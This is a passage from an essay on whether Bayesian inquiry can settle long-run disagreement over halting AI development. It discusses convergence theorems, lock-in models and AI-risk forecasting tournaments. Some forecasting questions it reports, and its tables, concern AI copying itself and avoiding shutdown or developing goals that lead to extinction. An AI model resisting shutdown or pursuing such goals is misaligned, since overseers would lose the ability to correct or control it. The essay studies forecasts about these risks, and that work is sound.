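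Mailath and Samuelson use the result to study a firm that wants customers to believe it always works hard. If customers initially give even a small probability to the firm being of this kind, it can work hard until they come to expect it. The number of periods in which they expect poor work has a limit that doesn't depend on how much the firm values later profits, so a sufficiently patient firm can ignore the delay. A government that must decide on the halt next year can't ignore it, because its one decision could easily fall within the first 230 periods.

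### "In the long run we are all dead"

The economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead has become a standard objection to convergence theorems. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, finds the philosophical version in Rudolf Carnap (1945) and Michael Friedman (1979). Carnap complained that requiring eventual convergence demands nothing of people in the short run, which is what they care about.

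Lin answers that requiring convergence constrains what people may believe today. Bayes' rule ties a person's posteriors to their prior, so a requirement on opinions after a million observations is also a requirement on opinions before the first. Lin compares this to a seesaw, where fixing the height of one end fixes the height of the other.

The main example concerns whether all ravens are black. Suppose somebody gives this a probability of one half and divides the other half among the possible positions of the first raven that isn't black. If the division is even over infinitely many positions, each position gets zero (or an infinitesimal, if the theory allows them), and no number of black ravens raises the probability that all are black noticeably above one half. Ben's opinion that the lamp might burn out, but not on any particular day, had the same defect. Lin's norm rules out both opinions.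 If the person instead gives half of the remaining probability to the first raven, a quarter to the second and so on, ten black ravens are enough to raise the probability that all are black to 0.999.

The norm can be demanding. Lin cites a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about fitting curves to data with increasingly complex models, where the prior is uniform within each level of complexity. For opinions to converge to the true curve, the prior probabilities must fall extremely fast as the models become more complex, which amounts to a strong preference for simplicity. Bayesians who require only coherence do not require this preference.

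Lin also denies that people should choose their beliefs for the sake of a future in which they will be dead. Lin treats the long run as a thought experiment, like the brain in a vat. We imagine a scientist with an enormous amount of evidence, judge what that scientist ought to believe, and work backwards to what the scientist could reasonably have believed at the start. The thought experiment can be informative even if nobody ever has that much evidence.

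This is a good answer to Carnap, but it helps Ana and Ben very little. Suppose Ana's prior would bring her to the truth about S in every possible world. Ben's prior could be exactly like hers except that his odds on S are 3/13 of hers. In every world where her odds grow without limit or shrink to zero, his do the same. Lin's norm therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.35, or to any other starting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

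The norm also doesn't require people to learn quickly. Someone could spread the doubtful half of the raven prior over possibilities in which the first non-black raven comes after the billionth raven. This opinion would still converge to the truth, but the first billion black ravens would have no effect on it. Lin accepts that convergence doesn't show that people are already close to the truth, and warns against assuming so without knowing the rate.

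Lin wants people to strive for the highest standard of convergence achievable in each problem. If S is not identified, no method can reach the truth about it in every possible world, so the norm can't require that. Where convergence is possible, Ana and Ben would each have to say when the outcomes they fear might appear, since they couldn't predict a disaster while giving zero probability to every date. That would make their opinions easier to test, but a government still wouldn't know which of them to follow this year.

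### Late, lost and survivor-only evidence

Some evidence arrives only after the decision. If Ana and Ben learn in fifty years whether a halt would have worked, the merging theorem still applies to their dispute. That evidence comes too late to improve the decision about this halt, but it may improve later ones.

Other evidence never arrives because somebody has destroyed it or nobody recorded it. Peirce called such facts "buried secrets". For the halt, the crucial fact could be how close a careless developer had come to a dangerous system before the governments acted. Suppose the only evidence of this is in internal records, and each record has a 10% chance of being deleted each year. After thirty years about 4% of the records would be left, so waiting would reduce the evidence left to collect.

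Lost evidence violates the theorem's conditions in one of two ways. If people had a record but lost it and forgot its contents, their partition has become coarser instead of finer. If they never read the record, the stream of evidence is incomplete.

Some evidence about human extinction can exist only in futures with nobody left to use it. Suppose continuing without a halt has a 20% chance of killing everyone within fifty years on a high-risk theory, and a 2% chance on a low-risk theory. Ana gives the high-risk theory a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.35.

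| After fifty years without a halt | Ana's probability of the high-risk theory | Ben's probability of the high-risk theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has survived | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Humanity has died out | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

Extinction would be strong evidence for the high-risk theory, because it is ten times as probable on that theory as on the other. Updating on it would remove most of the disagreement between Ana and Ben. The second row of the table shows this correctly as a matter of mathematics, but nobody would be alive to hold those opinions. Survival is weak evidence for the low-risk theory and leaves the disagreement almost unchanged.

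Before the fifty years begin, Ana's probability of 0.7 equals the average of her two possible later probabilities, as it should for any Bayesian. But if she averages only over the futures in which she is alive, she should expect to become less worried. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens can therefore appear to support only the less worried party. Some philosophers would deny that survivors should count their own survival as evidence at all, since they could not have observed anything else. In that case, Ana and Ben would learn nothing from surviving fifty years about which theory was true.

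Survivors can still learn from near misses. If the high-risk theory also predicts many accidents that kill nobody, then counting such accidents over fifty years could distinguish the theories quite well. But people would have to record the accidents honestly, so the problem of deleted records applies here too.

### Lock-in and the cost of confirming it

The far future might be easier to predict than all this suggests if the world settles into a lasting state, such as a constitution, a set of values or the survival of civilization. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models attempts to bring about such a state. For an attempt to make a long-run difference, the good state must last once someone has brought it about, and the bad state must last if no one does, because otherwise the same improvement would soon happen anyway.

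Tarsney supposes that the difference somebody makes will last until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event. A later war could destroy a civilization that earlier people had saved, for example, or another intelligent species could evolve after humanity had died out. If such events occur at a constant rate of r a year, the probability that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The expected value of the attempt is then

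p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change in the probability that the world will be in the good state when the far future begins, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now. The variable t is the number of years after that, and v(t) is how much better the good state is than the bad one in year t. In one version of the model, v(t) eventually grows with the cube of time because civilization spreads through space in every direction.

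The results depend heavily on r. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. On one set of cautious assumptions, preventing extinction has the higher expected value only if r is below about 0.000135, which is one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

| Rate of nullifying events | Average time until the first | Chance that a difference lasts 30 years | Chance that it lasts 1,000 years |
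|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 100 years | 0.74 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 a year | 1,000 years | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 a year | 10,000 years | 0.997 | 0.90 |

So lasting lock-in makes the far future more predictable. Someone who knew the bottom row was correct could predict a feature of the world a thousand years ahead with 90% confidence. This is the optimist's best reply to the claim that all influence on the far future is eventually lost in chaos.

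It doesn't settle S, because p determines the sign of the total. Tarsney notes that p can be negative, but that people will consider an attempt only if they judge p to be positive. He also sets aside harmful side effects and assumes precise probabilities. Ana and Ben disagree about the possibilities he sets aside. If Ana thinks the halt makes a good lasting state more likely and Ben thinks it makes one less likely, a lower r raises the stakes for both of them without bringing them closer to agreement.

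The rate r is also hard to learn from observation. Even if these rates applied from today, the middle and bottom rows would differ by less than three percentage points after thirty years. Ana would need about 2,400 years without a nullifying event to multiply her odds by 19 in favor of a rate of 0.000135 over a rate ten times as high. Distinguishing the top row from the bottom one is easier, but ten years without an event still gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, the same as a single weak observation in the first example.

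In its first decades, a regime that nobody can remove looks much like one that will fall in a century. By the time its survival is good evidence that it is permanent, the regime may have had centuries to eliminate whatever could have ended it, so people who wait for that evidence will get it too late to use it.

Ana and Ben could get some evidence about lock-in before an arrangement became permanent by studying the causes of lock-in, rather than waiting to see whether the arrangement persisted. Researchers could study what normally brings regimes down, such as disloyal soldiers, succession crises or foreign rivals, and ask whether AI would remove each cause. Tarsney considers the possibility that some features of institutions can settle into any of several stable arrangements. If we knew which features those were, we could influence them while they were still changeable. But he also allows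 that we may understand too little about how societies change to identify them.

### When waiting is worth it

Whether governments should delay depends on what they would learn and whether they could still act on it. The earlier study, which is right about S 80% of the time, raised Ana's expected value from 4 units to 5 and Ben's from 0 to 1.5.

Suppose the study takes several years, and let k be the probability that a halt will still be possible and equally valuable when the study ends. If the opportunity to halt has gone by then, the result is the same as not halting. Ana's expected value from waiting is 5k, so she prefers to wait only if k is above 0.8. Ben's is 1.5k, so he prefers to wait as long as k is above zero. If the opportunity has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, Ana will wait four years for the study but not five.

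A proposal to do more research before deciding therefore favors Ben. He loses nothing, because governments are doing what he recommends while the research goes on, but Ana gives up part of what she expects to gain. The proposal would favor Ana if the halt were already in force and would stay in force until the study was finished. The value of the study depends on how much time remains, as in the exploration model, where learning was useful only if enough turns were left to apply it.

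Delay also doesn't help if the evidence is too weak to change anyone's choice. Suppose that instead of the study, governments get one observation a year with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. After four unfavorable years in a row, Ana's probability would be 0.61 and she would still favor the halt. After four favorable years, Ben's would be 0.44 and he would still oppose it. It would take at least nine years to change her mind and seven to change his. If governments can't keep the option open that long, they should either pay for stronger evidence or decide without it.

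Some evidence comes only from acting. Nobody can observe whether developers obey a halt until there is one, so another year of debate would reveal little about secret training runs. A short trial halt might reveal much more, particularly if it lapsed as soon as anyone broke it. Ben could object that even a short trial might let a careless developer take an irreversible lead. If he is right, the trial would remove the choice it was meant to inform. Ana could object to waiting for the same reason if an unsafe system might appear in the meantime.

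## What forecasting studies of AI risk show

Nobody has tried a halt, but researchers have brought together well-informed people who disagree about AI risk, let them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their probabilities before and after. Their question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, was easier than Ana and Ben's because it has a deadline and people alive in 2101 could answer it without knowing how a different history would have gone. If informed people can't agree about that, we have less reason to expect them to agree about S.

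### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in AI or other fields that bear on human survival. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

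In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median probability given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a wider class of AI catastrophes, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is safer when nobody will soon check the forecast. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

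This may well be what happened, but a lack of movement isn't enough to show it. Ana and Ben reasoned perfectly about the trials of M, and could still expect to be no closer afterwards. The participants also shared mostly arguments. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from his or her beliefs, and so can learn from an argument only the facts it cites and that somebody finds it convincing. The merging theorem is about an endless stream of observations, and four months of discussion in 2022 produced very few that bear on 2100. The result is bad news only for people who hoped that arguments could replace evidence, and the optimist can fairly say that it doesn't count against the theorem.

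### Eight weeks between two camps

Some readers of the results suspected that the two sides had not properly understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were skeptics who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and various specialists whom the organizers expected to give an existential catastrophe a probability above 10%. "Existential catastrophe" here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

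The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other camp, in which both had to summarize the other's view.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

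Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. So some of the modest movement in the table came from news that both camps could see, rather than from anything a skeptic had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest. When the researchers asked everybody for the best arguments on each side, the two camps' lists largely matched. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned camp's case left out one argument, that human survival would need many things to go right. The skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction would need many things to go wrong. The two camps were therefore starting from opposite defaults, and someone could easily repeat the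 other side's arguments accurately without noticing this.

The study provides little evidence about absolute continuity. Even the most doubtful skeptic began at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, not zero, and Nielsen and Stewart are worried about differences over infinite sequences, which no survey could ask about. The critics' broader point, that agreement depends on how much structure people's priors already share, looks more plausible given how little changed in eight weeks.

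### How much a near-term answer would be worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one of which would have an answer by 2030.

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each answer should remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about a claim with probability p is its entropy:

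H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a probability of p and a "yes" to the crux a probability of c, and would move to p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. The share of uncertainty that the crux should remove is then

1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

In one of the researchers' examples, Alice puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her entropy is 0.500 now and should average 0.490 afterwards, so learning the answer should remove only about 2% of her uncertainty on average. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. For each person's single best question, the median share of uncertainty removed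 was 5.3% for the concerned and 9.5% for the skeptics.

A small share can still matter for a decision. If Alice would support a costly precaution only when the risk exceeded 25%, this crux would have a 35% chance of changing her choice. Someone who values inquiry because it improves decisions, rather than because it brings certainty, has no reason to be discouraged by the 2%.

The researchers used a separate measure for the gap between two people. In an ideal case, one person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%, but they agree about what the evidence would mean: both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove nearly all of their disagreement.

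None of the real cruxes came close. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. As with Ana and Ben's studies, even this narrowing depends on the two sides expecting different answers. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

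| Answer by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two deadly incidents, the later one worse | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
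| AI reaches a set standard of forecasting skill | 26% | 21% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

The entries are median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants gave the "yes" figures, and the researchers calculated the "no" figures from participants' other answers. A bad result from the testers would multiply the median skeptic's probability by ten but still leave the two camps' medians 24 percentage points apart. The gap would remain partly for a mathematical reason. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so someone at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%.

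The row about deadly incidents is odder, because a yes would make the skeptics more worried and the concerned group less worried. The two groups' likelihood ratios are therefore on opposite sides of 1, though here this would bring their estimates closer together. The concerned participants may have been assuming that governments would react. But when they had spent about ten minutes on an earlier version of the question, their median after a yes was 37%, not 17%. The researchers had rewritten the question in between, so the participants did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, a believer in cluelessness can fairly cite this result, because after an hour's thought about some fairly dramatic evidence, specialists took it as a reason to lower their estimate rather than raise it, as they had before.

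Each camp also cared a great deal about what its own peers would think. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something new had been learned. If so, the camps partly learn about AI through different people, and they have less evidence in common than the theorem requires.

The 5% figure applies to one crux at a time. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, so learning all the answers due by 2030 might close much more of the gap than learning the answer to the best crux alone. They also acknowledge that there may be better cruxes that nobody proposed.

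### Similar fears on different dates

The camps were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and widened the question to include halving the population or making human life miserable. The median probability was 40% in the concerned camp and 30% among the skeptics. The concerned camp's odds were about 1.6 times the skeptics' odds, compared with about 208 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

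The two groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would exist. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

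The thousand-year figures give Ana and Ben little reason for optimism. The camps agreed more about the distant future than about this century, but they would still draw different conclusions about a halt. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2045 would value a year's delay, but someone who expects it in 2450 would probably think it pointless, because researchers would have four more centuries anyway. The agreement also didn't result from shared evidence, so it isn't an example of merging.

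Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to outlooks that have little to do with AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted for predicting the future.

Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is against them by default. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that a theory that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is probably not strong enough to be an exception. I find this reply persuasive as a reason for the concerned camp to lower its estimates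 somewhat, but less so as a reason to go all the way to 0.12%, because the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that typically closed within months.

### Scoring the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

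| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outsider who had thought the two groups equally reliable about AI could treat their forecasts as rival hypotheses. The Olympiad result favors the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Together, the four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they clearly aren't, since one general underestimate of AI progress would explain all four. The true ratio is therefore much lower.

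This supports the experts, but only on the speed of AI progress. Both camps in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress would not raise the skeptics' estimate of the danger much unless it also changed their minds about AI systems' goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, or how society would respond.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule of predicting no change.

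The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on short-run questions had any particular view of long-run risk, and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This fits DiGiovanni's complaint that nobody has direct evidence that our judgments about the far future are any good, and it means a government can't easily choose between Ana and Ben by checking their records. But the test was weak, because a question that forecasters can do well on by predicting no change does little to separate the good ones from the lucky ones. The institute hopes to learn more from the questions that resolve in 2030.

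### Whether the camps have moved

More recent evidence comes from the institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which track what members believe about AI and why. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which rates credit cards 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. It asked again in April and May 2026.

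According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts widened.

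The two groups also agree closely about artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th percentile professional at almost all non-physical work. Both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months up to October 2026 and also found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated progress the most, so their forecasts needed a larger correction.

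Experts and superforecasters started with different views and watched the same AI models appear. On the questions those models were relevant to, most of the difference between the two groups disappeared without either having to persuade the other. This is the best evidence in the AI forecasting literature for the optimistic view that inquiry resolves long-run disagreement.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters put it at 70% and experts at 62%. But the report gives only the experts' forecasts for AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have changed their views on the question that divided the tournament.

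Forecasting studies of AI risk show how far apart experts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the panel experts' probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050, and contrasts it with the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given for human extinction within a few decades. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Extinction is a narrower event than the catastrophe the panel considered, so the disagreement is larger than these numbers suggest. Harford himself compares giving such a figure to making up a number.

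Some of the 2023 cruxes are already becoming clearer. The concerned group said they would lower their forecast to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, presumably meaning that they became less worried. But Paul Christiano, one of the best known of those researchers, has become more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

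*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters have equaled or beaten the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In 2023, the concerned group gave a 33% chance that the crux on AI forecasting skill would resolve yes by 2030, and the skeptics gave 19%. Even if this achievement meets the exact wording of the question, the table suggests that it should raise the concerned group's estimates of AI risk only from about 21% to 26%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.2%. Progress that would have surprised both groups in 2023 can leave most of their disagreement in place, because neither group thought they disagreed mainly about AI forecasting skill.

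### Forecasts about a pause

One of the 2023 questions, about a six-month pause by 2030, comes close to Ana and Ben's dispute. The concerned group gave the pause a median probability of 5%, and the skeptics gave it 3%. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 9% if the pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. For the skeptics, the figures were 0.09% and 0.10%.

Both camps therefore associated a pause with lower risk, and Ana might cite this in favor of S. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants reported what they would believe if they learned of an event, not what the event would cause. Suppose that governments order a pause only if they already take the danger seriously, and that the risk in that case is 9% with or without the pause. The participants' numbers would then be correct even though the pause would not reduce the risk, so Ben could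 accept all of them and keep his 0.35.

The 2026 panel's forecasts have the same limitation. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In this case, though, both optimists and pessimists explained the difference, writing that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This causal explanation supports Ana's claim that a year would be useful, but it doesn't address Ben's fear that only careful developers would stop.

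AI forecasters may eventually help with such questions, but among the skills Alexander says they have not yet demonstrated is conditional forecasting, which means estimating how one event would affect the chance of another.

The camps may also need less agreement than they think. Many skeptics said that their own low estimates were still alarmingly high, and one participant argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. People who think this way could support the same safety measures even if their risk estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, just as Ana and Ben could both back a better-designed halt. They would still have to agree that the measures reduce the risk. None of these forecasters tried to judge whether a pause would make the far future better, or to allow for possibilities nobody had thought of, so the argument from unawareness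 remains untested.
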